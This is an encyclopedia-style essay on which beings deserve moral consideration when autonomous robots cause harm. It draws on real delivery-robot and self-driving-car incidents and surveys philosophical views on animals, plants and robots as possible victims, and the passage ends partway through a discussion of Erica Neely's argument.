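# Moral consideration owed to humans and other beings harmed by autonomous robots

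## Who can be wronged when a robot causes harm

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in the physical world without a person choosing each action. These robots now carry passengers and takeaway meals, clean floors, work on farms, kill pests and fight in wars, and they sometimes injure people and animals and break things. Much of the discussion of these events concerns safety and liability. A more basic moral question is which of the things a robot might harm deserve consideration for their own sake, and how harm to each of them should count when software selects the robot's next movement.

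Collisions with autonomous robots have already injured people, killed an animal and damaged property. At Arizona State University, a Starship delivery robot abruptly changed direction and knocked down a university employee, injuring her, then reversed towards her while she lay on the ground, according to a police report obtained by 404 Media. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that a cyclist in Jersey City sued after a collision with a delivery robot left him with a broken shoulder and a head injury. Fortune (2023) reported that a Waymo car in autonomous mode killed a dog in San Francisco. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1567*).

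In one hypothetical case, a delivery robot's brakes fail as it rolls down a sloping pavement. It can still steer, but only into a pedestrian, a dog, a flower bed, or another delivery robot waiting at the kerb. Most people would choose the flowers or the other robot without much thought. Explaining why takes several distinctions, and people who agree about the flowers may disagree about the dog.

### Damage, harm and wrong

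Flowers and parked robots can be damaged, meaning only that they end up in worse condition. Harm is a narrower concept. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) define harming a being as setting back its interests and leaving it worse off, and they find it hard to imagine that a rock has an interest in not being kicked. People do sometimes say that rust harms a car or that an antibiotic harms a bacterium. Coghlan and Parker allow this usage but point out that nobody wrongs the car or the bacterium. To wrong a being is to violate a duty owed to it.

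Someone who steers a robot into a flower bed out of spite wrongs the gardener, not the flowers. The philosophers David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum make the same point about a painting and a working car in their chapter *Moral Status*. They suspect that people who extend moral concern to plants assume that every living thing has interests. In their view, a being has interests only if things can go better or worse from its point of view, which requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Not everyone accepts that restriction. On this view, a damaged robot isn't wronged either, unless machines can have experiences, which is also disputed.

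Someone can also be harmed without being wronged, or wronged without being harmed. If a robot's brakes fail although the manufacturer and the operator took every reasonable precaution, and the robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, she has been harmed, but it is not obvious that anyone wronged her. An operator who knowingly sends out a robot with bad brakes arguably wrongs the people along its route even if it hits nobody. The philosopher Clare Palmer, whom Coghlan and Parker discuss, reserves the word "harm" for what moral agents do. On her usage, we could not say that the robot's collision harmed the dog until we had traced it to some person's act. Coghlan and Parker's broader usage is more practical for robots because it lets us say that the dog was harmed, since it is worse off, before we work out who is to blame.

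Moral theories differ in how much they rely on the idea of wronging a being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, utilitarians can express everything essential by counting a being's pleasures and pains when they calculate the best overall result. Non-utilitarians hold that we have reasons to act for a being's sake that come before this calculation and may conflict with it, and that someone who disregards those reasons wrongs the being. A utilitarian designer would give the robot a quantity to minimise, while a non-utilitarian would probably also prohibit some movements even when they would improve the total.

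### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Brey (2014) describes the traditional view that only human beings are moral agents, and that moral agents know right from wrong and can choose freely on the basis of their deliberation. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. In DeGrazia and Millum's formal analysis of this idea, a being X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and have those obligations for X's own sake. They then propose a tighter version on which X must have interests and the obligations must be based on those interests.

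Neither version requires X to have obligations in return. A newborn cannot tell right from wrong, and nobody blames her for pulling hair. She has no plans and no sense of her life as a story, so she is not even a "person" on the demanding definition that DeGrazia and Millum adopt, but they consider her moral status beyond doubt. Similarly, the dog on the pavement cannot be at fault for running out without looking, but this does not reduce what a driver owes it, if a driver owes it anything. Most human adults are both agents and patients, and being responsible for harm does not stop them from being owed moral consideration. A soldier who has surrendered, for example, may have to answer in court for what he did an hour earlier, but still nobody may shoot him.

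Calling a delivery robot an "autonomous agent" does not settle whether it can be blamed. In writing about AI, "agent" usually means something that acts, without implying that it bears responsibility. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, starts by defining an agent as any system that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it over time, and observes that at this level of description a person does not differ from an earthquake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that "autonomous" in computer science tends to mean that a machine can carry out complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop, whereas in moral philosophy it can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives.

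### Whether a being counts, and how much

A dog has moral status if it counts morally. Its moral weight is how much its interests count against comparable interests of someone else. Some philosophers call status "considerability" and weight "significance." Coghlan and Parker assume that sentient animals have moral status but deliberately leave their weight open, since people who agree about status often disagree about weight.

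The word "comparable" is important in that definition because two beings can have the same status even if one stands to lose more than the other. If the robot must hit either the pedestrian or the dog at a speed that would kill, nearly everyone would spare the pedestrian, but this doesn't show that her interests weigh more. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on quite different grounds, that death is far worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that alone would give us a much stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit, even if the two had the same status.

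A slow, padded robot might cause the same moderate pain, for the same few minutes, whether it bumped the pedestrian or the dog. DeGrazia and Millum hold that causing the pain would be equally problematic morally in both cases. Someone who believes in degrees of moral status can say that the pedestrian's pain still counts for more. Much of the dispute about humans and animals is over whether equal pains count equally, and the fatal version of the collision obscures this question because the stakes differ. DeGrazia and Millum still do not treat dogs and people alike overall. They think that persons have a much broader array of interests, including in relationships and projects, and also have rights that block some sacrifices for the greater good.

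Special relationships can similarly mislead us about moral status. A parent has an extra reason not to kill his own child, but that child has the same moral status as a stranger's. If the robot's owner would swerve to miss her own dog and hit a stray, her choice reflects her attachment to her dog and doesn't show that the stray has a lower moral status.

### Duties to a being and duties about it

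A person can have a duty that concerns a thing without owing it to that thing. For example, the duty to keep robots off a gardener's flower bed concerns the flowers but is owed to the gardener. Immanuel Kant thought that our duties concerning animals work the same way. On his view, animals lack moral status because they lack reason, but a person who treats them cruelly may develop habits of mind that lead him to mistreat human beings, who do have moral status. Kant concluded that people owe it to one another to avoid cruelty to animals.

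DeGrazia and Millum test such views with the case of a bird that someone beats to death for no reason. The bird has no owner, so the wrong cannot be damage to property, and nobody will ever find out, so it cannot be the distress of people who care about animals. The act still seems wrong, and they conclude that the only adequate explanation is that the bird itself has moral status. The argument is effective against the appeal to property and distress, but less so against Kant, because a secret beating can harden the person who carries it out just as a public one can. Kant's account is vulnerable because it rests on a psychological prediction. If people who beat birds turned out to become gentler with their neighbours, his reason against the beating would disappear, but few of us think that the beating would then be fine.

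Kant's account is harder to defend when a robot causes the harm. A robot has no character to coarsen, and the person who wrote its steering rule may have done so years before the collision and may never have hurt a dog. A defender of Kant could answer that leaving dogs out of a specification is itself a habit that hardens people. That may be true, but the link to mistreating people is less direct and more speculative than in the case of the man with the bird.

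In practice, duties to an animal and duties to people concerning that animal often coincide. The dog in San Francisco was off its leash when it ran from a homeless encampment into the side of a Waymo car moving at about 23 miles per hour. The safety driver reported that a parked vehicle had hidden it. Waymo's spokesperson later spoke of "the trust and safety of the communities we are in", which expresses concern for people. Anyone who had cared for the dog was among the people with a claim. If a car hits a stray that nobody misses, there is very little to object to on the indirect view, but on the direct view the central complaint remains that the animal itself was wronged. Coghlan and Parker report that most philosophers and scientists now take the direct view, though the bird example alone is not a full argument for it.

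### What the victim loses

How much a collision harms its victim depends on what makes a life go well or badly. Coghlan and Parker set out the standard accounts. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, though they can define pain broadly enough to include fear, loneliness and boredom. Desire theorists consider whether the animal gets what it wants. Objective list theorists hold that things such as health, bodily integrity, play, company and control over one's surroundings are good for a being at least partly independently of what it feels or wants.

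A robot that breaks a dog's leg harms the dog on hedonist, desire-based and objective list accounts of wellbeing, because the injury hurts, frustrates the dog's wish to run, and takes away health and play. There is less agreement about a painless death, such as when a heavy, fast robot kills the dog before it feels anything. Some thinkers deny that death itself harms an animal, perhaps because animals have no desires about the future for death to thwart. Others reply that some animals do have such desires, or that death deprives the animal of a future that would have been good for it. A hedonist who counts only the pain of the collision will find nothing bad in it, while one who counts the pleasures the dog would have had will find a serious loss. An objective list theorist will most naturally point to the lost years of play and company. But Coghlan and Parker note that adherents of any of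 these accounts can accept the argument from lost futures, and that none of them has to.

Software may have to choose between killing a dog and injuring it, and the better choice depends on whether a painless death harms the dog. If it doesn't, a collision that kills the dog at once is better than a glancing blow that leaves it in pain for a month before it recovers. If death harms the dog by taking away a good future, the glancing blow is usually better.

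The accounts also disagree about animals that nobody injures. Coghlan and Parker imagine an AI system that keeps animals in close confinement, with plenty of pleasure and little pain, but without the activities, choices and relationships that free-living animals have. A hedonist might praise this system, while an objective list theorist might condemn it. If the confinement also caused considerable distress, which is closer to conditions on many real farms, both could condemn it.

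### Who owes the consideration

A claim to consideration needs somebody to meet it. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers agree that present computers are not moral agents in the sense of being able to bear moral responsibility. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that nobody can punish a computer because it cannot suffer. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies", which may behave like moral agents but lack sentience. Others argue that programming undermines the autonomy that responsibility requires, or that computers do not understand the information they process. Daniel Dennett, however, thought that a machine able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be responsible, and John Sullins would count a robot as a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's job and understood its role and duties. Sullins expected such machines to be some time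 away, and pavement delivery robots are far less capable than the one he describes.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a more limited kind of machine agency. They call a system an agent if it responds to its environment, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. Floridi later compared such machines to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives without being responsible for it. He would call a robot "accountable" for a collision because it was the source, and would have engineers modify it, but he grants that blaming it would be ridiculous. He also leaves it to people to set the maximum level of error allowed for a machine. On this theory, as on the traditional one, the injured pedestrian therefore still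 has to address her complaint to people.

The people responsible when a robot causes harm include the designers who write its rules, the owners and operators who decide where and when to run it, and the regulators who permit it on the pavement. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis found that when computers took over decisions about benefits and speeding tickets, responsibility moved from the officials who met the public to the managers and computer experts who turned the law into algorithms. Responsibility shifts in a similar way when a designer's rule replaces a driver's judgment. We excuse much in a driver who swerves into a dog because she has half a second to think, but a designer has months to write a rule that meets her duty to both the pedestrian and the dog. A rule that leaves out the dog is not neutral. As an example of harm through ignorance, recklessness or prejudice, Coghlan and Parker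 list self-driving cars whose programmers did not equip them to avoid small animals.

People can be blamed only within the limits of what they could reasonably have known. Serve Robotics said that all three of its robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass of the bus shelter. That may excuse the company the first time. It has since changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their perception software and hardware, so it would be harder to excuse if it happened again. A robot from Coco, the city's other operator, broke a second shelter in a crash that Coco confirmed to Government Technology.

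Chicago has duties of its own. About 100 delivery robots operate there under a pilot programme that lapses after May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The city has also opened a category on its 311 line for complaints about the robots. A pedestrian can use that line, but a dog depends on someone to call on its behalf, or on the council to ask the companies about dogs before it votes.

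## Which animals and other living things count, and why

A designer who wants a robot to spare animals has to decide which ones. Nearly everyone would include dogs. Whether the robot should also slow down for a pigeon, a crab or a bed of nettles depends on why dogs count. Most philosophers who write about animals say dogs count because they can suffer. A few say it is because they are alive, and on that view nettles count too.

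### The argument from suffering

Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, thought that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed this thought in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, extend it to machines. Applied to a robot, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever suffers.
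2. Some animals other than humans suffer.
3. Like interests deserve like consideration, whoever has them.
4. Therefore, a machine's decision rule that gives these animals' suffering no weight is unjustified.

Hardly anyone denies that suffering is bad for whoever suffers. Pain can be useful, as when a shock from an electronic collar keeps a cow off a road, but the collar works only because the cow dislikes the shock. Critics of moral consideration for animals usually argue that the cow's suffering gives other people no moral reason to prevent it, because only a rational or self-conscious being has that sort of claim. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reply that torturing a dog seems very different from smashing a computer, whether or not the dog is rational. A critic may not share this intuition, but the critic's view also has trouble with ordinary human cases.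 A dentist has a reason to treat a mathematician's toothache because it hurts, regardless of the patient's ability to do mathematics.

Few scientists would now agree with René Descartes and his followers, who denied that animals suffer at all and took the cries of dogs under dissection for the reactions of unfeeling machines. As Singer and Tse point out, other vertebrates share much of our evolutionary history and have similar nervous systems. They react to injury much as we do, and painkillers reduce those reactions. No single observation rules out the possibility that the drugs only suppress an unfelt reflex, but a sceptic would still have to explain why similar nervous systems with a common origin produce pain in humans but not in dogs.

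The claim that like interests deserve like consideration is more controversial. Singer and Tse defend this principle, which implies that the pedestrian's pain and the dog's count equally if a slow robot hurts both to the same degree. Giving the dog's pain less weight merely because of its species is speciesism, a word they use to suggest a parallel with racism and sexism. But someone who thinks that a fish feels less pain than a person from the same hook, and gives its pain less weight for that reason, isn't a speciesist, even if they are mistaken about fish.

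Many people reject equal consideration but still think animals count for something. Others grant that animals have some value in their own right but ignore it in practice, an attitude the philosopher Mary Midgley called "relative dismissal". She thought it often rests on a picture of compassion as a scarce fluid, so that giving some to animals leaves less for people. Coghlan and colleagues answer that early defenders of animals also campaigned for women's and children's rights, and that laws against cruelty need not burden people heavily. They admit that people disagree far more about duties to animals than about duties to one another.

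The conclusion about robots doesn't depend on settling that disagreement. Anyone who agrees that animals' suffering deserves some weight can condemn a rule that gives it none, and Singer and Tse address their argument to people who accept that premise.

A self-driving car that hits a squirrel has not necessarily followed a rule that gives squirrels no moral weight. If the car could avoid the squirrel only by braking hard in front of a lorry, even a rule that gave the squirrel's suffering substantial weight would keep the car moving, because braking would endanger the people inside. On an empty road, the same rule would make the car brake, since its passengers would be delayed by only a second or two. Under a rule that gave squirrels no weight, the car would hit the animal in both cases.

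In 2022, Singer and Tse found no evidence of AI systems designed to protect animals on the road, apart from dogs, cats and animals large enough to damage the car, such as moose. In their later slides, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, they blame commercial incentives. Hitting dogs harms a manufacturer's reputation, and hitting moose harms its cars and passengers, but hitting squirrels does the manufacturer no harm. A rule that protects moose only for the passengers' sake gives a moose's suffering as little weight as a squirrel's.

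Vehicles kill between 89 and 340 million birds a year on US roads, according to one estimate that Singer and Tse cite. They think killing animals this way was always a moral problem, even if slow reactions sometimes excused the drivers. If a company with better cameras and faster braking could prevent many of these deaths with little burden on people, it would need a better reason for not doing so than that human drivers have always hit animals.

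### Humans with similar minds

The argument from species overlap challenges the view that being human is what makes a being count morally. Some humans, such as newborns and people with very severe cognitive impairments, have mental capacities similar to those of some animals. We are certain that these humans count morally. If there is no other relevant difference between them and the animals, then to be consistent, we must accept that the animals count too. Coghlan and Parker distinguish this conclusion from the stronger one that the animals count equally. They report that opponents have found the argument difficult to undermine.

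Anyone who thinks that harm to animals matters less than similar harm to humans has to say what difference justifies this. The simplest answer is species membership. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued that humans have rights as a kind because they are normally capable of moral judgment, so even a human who lacks this capacity has them. But we don't usually assign entitlements this way. We don't give a driving licence to someone who can't drive on the grounds that most adults can. Cohen's defenders can reply that an impaired human has suffered a misfortune, whereas a dog that can't reason has lost nothing. This may well be a reason to give the human special help, but it is much harder to see why it would make a dog's broken leg matter less, let alone not at all.

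Other philosophers appeal to kinship. Bernard Williams thought that human beings may favour one another as members of the same group, without claiming that humans are the most important beings in any absolute sense. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to comparing people like her daughter with animals by their mental capacities, and emphasises their human relationships. These are serious reasons for doing more for fellow humans, but less convincing reasons for doing nothing for anyone else. For example, a father may save his own child before a stranger's, but he may not run over the stranger's child to save a little time.

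Contract theorists think of morality as the rules that rational people would accept for living together. Animals get no direct protection because they can't negotiate or keep agreements, but the same reasoning seems to exclude newborns. Peter Carruthers replied that rational people would still protect all humans, because excluding some would cause distress and instability and there is no sharp line at which to stop. But this makes the newborn's protection depend on how other people feel and behave, as the dog's did on Kant's account, and that seems to be the wrong reason for not hurting a baby. Mark Rowlands instead has the parties choose the rules without knowing which species they will belong to, which would give them good reason to protect animals. A critic could fairly ask why the parties shouldn't know their species. Rowlands answers that nobody earns their species, any more than they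 earn their parents' wealth.

The overlap argument seems strongest when used only to show that animals count. Kinship might still justify giving humans some priority. The argument applies only to animals whose minds resemble those of some human being, which plausibly includes dogs and pigs, but we can conclude little from it about bees.

### Rights and animal status

Animals can also matter morally under theories that are not based on minimising total suffering. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Tom Regan argued that some animals are "subjects of a life". They have beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of their own future, and their lives go well or badly for them whether or not they are useful to others. Regan thought that all such beings have equal inherent value and a right to respectful treatment. He was most confident about mammals at least a year old, so his theory may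 protect fewer animals than the argument from suffering does.

Christine Korsgaard reached a similar conclusion from Kant's starting point. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that when we pursue our own good, we treat it as something that others have reason to respect. Yet food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for us because we are animals, and would be even if we couldn't reason. We therefore can't consistently claim that our good matters and deny that the good of other animals does. Korsgaard accepts that dogs have no duties to us, because they can't make or follow moral laws, but she thinks we can still have duties to them.

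Suppose a company tests its collision-avoidance software by driving robots into a hundred dogs, and the results later save a thousand dogs. A utilitarian might approve if there were no gentler way to get the data. Regan would object that the company had used the hundred dogs as mere tools.

Coghlan and colleagues argue that we may owe more to animals that depend on us, such as pets and farm animals, than to animals that don't. A dairy farmer who uses milking robots needs a reason to hurt even the starlings in the roof, but he probably owes more to his cows, because he bred them and controls where they walk and what they eat.

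### Fish, crustaceans and insects

If sentience is what counts, we need to know which animals have it. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness stated in 2012 that mammals, birds and octopuses have the neurological basis for consciousness. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published by scientists and philosophers in April 2024, reported strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It added that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility when making decisions that affect an animal.

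The 2024 declaration is evidence of what informed people think, not a new experiment. A realistic possibility may also fall some way short of being probable. The declaration concerns consciousness in general, and an animal could perhaps see colours consciously without anything feeling good or bad to it. Such an animal would not be sentient in the sense that matters for the argument from suffering.

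Researchers disagree about whether fish feel pain, partly because they disagree about which brain structures pain requires. Brian Key has argued that fish can't feel pain because they lack the layered cortex that he considers necessary for it in humans. His opponents reply that other structures might produce pain. Birds also lack a mammalian cortex, yet few researchers conclude that birds feel nothing. Researchers therefore rely heavily on behavioural experiments. If an injured fish tends a wound, gives up food to avoid a shock or behaves normally again after a painkiller, each observation makes it somewhat more likely that fish feel pain, although a sceptic can propose an unconscious mechanism for any one of them.

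Crabs and lobsters are more distant from us, but Singer and Tse note that some countries protect them in animal welfare law because of evidence that they are probably sentient. Britain, for example, passed the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 after a review of the evidence led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Insects are even harder to judge. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) reviewed work on insect pain and found the strongest evidence in adult flies and cockroaches. They found weaker evidence in several other groups, partly because researchers had done fewer relevant experiments on them. According to Coghlan and Parker, scientists generally think that jellyfish and nematode worms lack the necessary neurological structures.

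In 2025, Kristin Andrews, Birch and Jeff Sebo set out in *Science* a way to study animal consciousness without first agreeing on a theory of it. Researchers identify behaviour or anatomy associated with a conscious experience in humans, look for it in other animals, and adjust their confidence as the markers accumulate. This seems sensible, though it gives probabilities rather than a definite list of conscious animals. It may also work less well for animals whose experiences are very unlike ours.

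### What to do when we aren't sure

Robot designers have to decide how to treat animals before this research is finished. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes a precautionary approach. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about the animal to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risks, and that panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, should judge what is proportionate.

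Sebo, in *The Moral Circle*, relies more directly on probability, arguing that we should give a being at least some consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. Next Big Idea Club's *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?* applies the same approach to all vertebrates, many invertebrates and even many near-future AI systems. People often take similar precautions for one another. A demolition crew that thinks there is a small chance someone is asleep in a building checks before it starts, and nobody regards the check as wasted if the building is empty.

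For a robot vacuum cleaner, steering around a beetle when its camera detects one might be a proportionate precaution, but stopping all cleaning until engineers can guarantee the safety of every mite would not be. Coghlan and Parker mention Oliver Bendel's work on animal-friendly vacuum cleaners, mowers and harvesters, and the burden of caution would differ for each of these machines. For cars, Singer and Tse suggest first identifying medium-sized vertebrates and then small ones. They expect that including invertebrates would be much harder technically and might provoke a backlash. This is a reasonable order of work, but neither difficulty shows that invertebrates don't matter.

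Precaution becomes more troubling when we count many animals together. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of books by Birch, Sebo and Webb Keane, insects might together have enough moral importance to outweigh human interests. A car can hit many insects on one summer journey. If each had even a small chance of suffering, and we added up the expected suffering without limit, we might have to conclude that most summer driving is wrong. Few people would accept this. We can accept a duty of precaution without accepting that sum, for instance by requiring only measures that people could reasonably be expected to adopt. But someone who stops adding just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion needs a principle for stopping. Any scheme that gives species numerical weights has this problem, among others.

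### Plants, species and ecosystems

The argument from suffering does not cover nettles. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every living thing deserves moral consideration because it pursues its own good in its own way. A nettle grows towards light and repairs damaged tissue, so a robot that crushes its roots makes it worse off even if the nettle feels nothing. Taylor thought that all living things have equal inherent worth. Robin Attfield agrees that living things without sentience have moral standing, but he allows that beings with more complex capacities can count for much more.

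The obvious objection to counting plants is that a nettle has no experiences to protect, so it is unclear for whose sake we would be sparing it. Taylor could reply that we call drought bad for a tree without supposing that the tree minds. But we could equally call a flat battery bad for a robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger when its power runs low. Taylor distinguished such machines from living things because the machines' goals come from their makers. A plant's tendencies came from natural selection, however, and it isn't obvious why that origin would give the plant a claim on us if the machine has none.

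Taylor's theory is also very demanding for farmers. A weeding robot may destroy thousands of plants in an hour. Taylor allowed people to harm other living things to meet basic needs, including food, but under his theory the farmer must still justify killing each weed. Attfield's ranking makes that justification easy, but it also gives weeds so little weight that counting them would rarely change what the robot did.

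Owe (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argues that it is an unfair bias to value something for its own sake in humans but not elsewhere. If we value human welfare for its own sake, this argument supports counting animals. It supports counting plants only if we value human life simply as life, and not for the experiences and relationships that fill it. Someone who believes that permanent unconsciousness is no better for a patient than death probably does not value life in that way. Owe also mentions things beyond the human case, such as biodiversity.

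Species and ecosystems raise a separate difficulty because they aren't individuals. Coghlan and Parker point out that a failure to breed may doom a species without harming any particular animal, while factory farming harms individual chickens without endangering chickens as a species. Protecting a species can require harming individuals, as when conservationists use machines to poison feral animals. Aldo Leopold, the American ecologist, judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the natural community. Regan objected that this approach would sacrifice individuals to the whole. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, survey many such theories and reject the view that only humans have value for their own sake, but this doesn't settle which of the other theories to accept.

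A robot company has reasons to protect plants and habitats even if it doesn't accept any life-centred theory. If its machines destroy a meadow, the voles and skylarks that live there lose their food and shelter, and people lose a place they enjoy. Life-centred and sentience-centred theories differ over whether to protect a meadow with no sentient inhabitants that nobody will ever visit or depend on, but such meadows must be rare.

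### Five ways to harm an animal

Robots can affect animals in ways other than collisions. Coghlan and Parker adapt a classification by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser to divide the harms AI does to animals by whether people intend them, whether society accepts them and how direct they are.

*Intentional harm that society condemns* includes using drones to find animals for the illegal wildlife trade. Coghlan and Parker think criminals will very likely use drones this way, because conservationists already use similar technology to protect the same animals. People also disturb marine mammals by illegally flying ordinary drones close to them.

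*Intentional harm that society accepts* is often legal and profitable. One example is a trap that recognises a feral animal and sprays it with poison. The designers may want to protect an endangered species, but the poisoned animal still suffers and dies, and the same may happen to an animal that the software misidentifies.

*Direct unintentional harm* can come from carelessness or from events that designers didn't foresee. In Canberra, nesting ravens attacked delivery drones, apparently because they saw the drones as a threat to their young or territory, and the trial stopped. Nobody had meant to disturb the birds, but after the first attack, anyone planning another flight near the nests would know that it could disturb them.

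*Indirect unintentional harm* takes longer to appear. When robots feed and monitor farm animals, the animals may become unused to people and suffer more stress when a person has to handle them. Farmers may also lose the experience that lets them notice when something is wrong with a particular cow. Coghlan and Parker acknowledge that greater distance from people could sometimes be good for animals, so one would have to compare farms to know how often this harm occurs.

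*Foregone benefits* arise when people could have developed AI to help animals but did something else. If a conservation group could not afford a drone to watch for poachers, the animals it would have saved are worse off than they might have been. Calling this harm is a stretch, because the animals are no worse off than before, and almost any spending decision deprives some animal of a possible benefit. Coghlan and Parker claim only that we can plausibly count such losses, and that some omissions may be culpable. A company that leaves a working animal detector switched off to save a few pence seems more culpable than a charity that never had the money to build one.

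Parker and Coghlan write in *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals* that delivery robots, drones, cars and lorries could kill or protect millions of animals. They describe the law in this area as absent or limited, so it matters more whether the people who write ethical guidance for AI consider animals at all.

### How far AI ethics has included animals

Work on AI ethics has mostly not given moral consideration to nonhumans. Owe describes a review in which she and Seth Baum looked for such consideration in earlier collections of AI ethics principles, in projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities), and in two academic anthologies. They define it as actively valuing nonhumans for their own sake. Their definition covers ecosystems and AI systems as well as animals, so their figures don't show how many documents considered animals in particular.

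Singer and Tse looked specifically for discussion of animals in technology ethics courses and research papers. They started with a public spreadsheet of syllabuses compiled by Casey Fiesler, then searched Google and Baidu for more courses in English and Chinese. They included only courses with detailed materials they could read, and no Chinese course qualified. Four of the hundreds of papers they reviewed discussed the ethics of AI's effects on animals in general terms.

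| Review | Material | Number examined | Number with relevant attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owe | Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 8, to any nonhumans |
| Owe | AGI projects | 45 | 5, to any nonhumans |
| Owe | Chapters in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 6, to any nonhumans |
| Owe | Chapters in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 4, to any nonhumans |
| Singer and Tse, 2022 paper | Courses | 71 | 1, to wildlife preservation |
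| Singer and Tse, 2022 paper | Statements of AI ethics | 68 | 2, to "sentient beings" |
| Singer and Tse, later slides | Courses | 77 | 0 |
| Singer and Tse, later slides | Papers and books | Over 200 | 7 |
| Singer and Tse, later slides | Statements of AI ethics | 72 | 1 |

The count probably fell from two statements to one because Singer and Tse used a stricter criterion in the slides. In the paper, they included statements that mention "sentient beings", whereas in the slides they counted only documents that discuss animals. The one that qualified was the Serbian government's guidelines of March 2023, which refer to animals that may feel pain, suffering, fear and stress.

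These counts are better evidence of what published documents contain than of what people think or teach. A lecturer might discuss animals without putting them on a syllabus. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) cites the same 71 courses and 68 statements, so it doesn't independently confirm the counts. But the two teams used different materials and criteria and both found very little mention of animals, so that finding is probably right.

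More recently, Coghlan and colleagues have examined individual guidelines. The Montréal Declaration, which followed public deliberations in 2017, is unusually inclusive because its first principle concerns the wellbeing of all sentient beings. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines ask developers to consider risks to animals, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not mention animals. The voluntary EU code of practice of 2025 gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what makers of general-purpose AI models should assess. Australia's principles and those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, refer to the environment or the planet rather than animals. *Seen but overlooked* observes that discussions of AI ethics often consider animals only collectively, as part of nature. A developer could satisfy an environmental principle by reducing a robot's energy use, even if the robot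 still injured hedgehogs.

Some critics consider voluntary guidelines worthless or even harmful, because companies can use them to look responsible and put off regulation. Coghlan and colleagues think the guidelines may still do modest good, partly by making people notice animals they would otherwise overlook. In the two anthologies that Owe and Baum read, the only nonhumans to receive dedicated attention were AI systems.

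## Whether robots and AI systems can themselves be victims

Suppose a delivery robot turns a corner too fast to stop for another company's robot, which is lying on its side across the pavement. The moving robot can crush the fallen one, swerve into a shop's display of crockery, or squeeze past a pedestrian, with a one in 1,000 chance of knocking her down.

The fallen robot's owner clearly has a claim. If the robot is worth £3,000 and the crockery £200, the designer has an ordinary reason to prefer breaking the crockery. It is harder to say whether the software should also give the robot some weight for its own sake. If it should, hitting the crockery might be better even if it were worth more than the robot, and some very small risks to the pedestrian might be worth taking to spare the robot.

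### Interests and sentience

In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) argues that a robot has moral status only if it is sentient. He bases this on the view he developed with Millum, that moral status requires interests and interests require sentience. Sentience here includes emotions as well as bodily sensations, so a robot without a sense of touch would still be sentient if it felt frustrated at getting a child to school late. The fallen delivery robot may have a sensor that registers its tilt and software that alerts the operator, but on this account, neither gives it a moral claim unless being on its side feels bad to it.

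DeGrazia also thinks that any being with interests has moral status, whatever it is made of. He says that denying a sentient robot moral status because it is artificial would be like speciesism, and he calls the belief that life in itself confers higher status "biologism". But a sentient robot would not automatically have a person's rights, since it might be able to suffer without any sense of its life as a story.

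The philosopher Frances Kamm presented DeGrazia with the difficult case of angel-like beings who are conscious and want to act morally but cannot feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. If someone stopped them from doing what they valued, they would seem to lose something that mattered to them. DeGrazia replies that if the angels care about their aims, they will tend to feel frustrated, which would make them sentient. If they are indifferent, nothing can hurt them, and he thinks much of the point of moral status is to protect the vulnerable.

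This reply is not decisive, because someone could be vulnerable to a project's failure without feeling bad about it. DeGrazia holds his view tentatively. He offers readers who think the angels have interests an amended version, in which a conscious being can have interests if it has either feelings or values. A robot that isn't conscious has no moral status on either version.

### Interests without pain

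In *Machines and the Moral Community*, Erica Neely (2012) argues that a being can have interests without sentience. A sadist who steps on someone's foot for fun wrongs her even if she has a rare condition that prevents her from feeling pain. Neely explains this by the victim's interests in keeping her body intact and directing her own life. Neely concludes that self-awareness is enough for interests, since a self-aware being can want to go on existing and have ideas about how to live.

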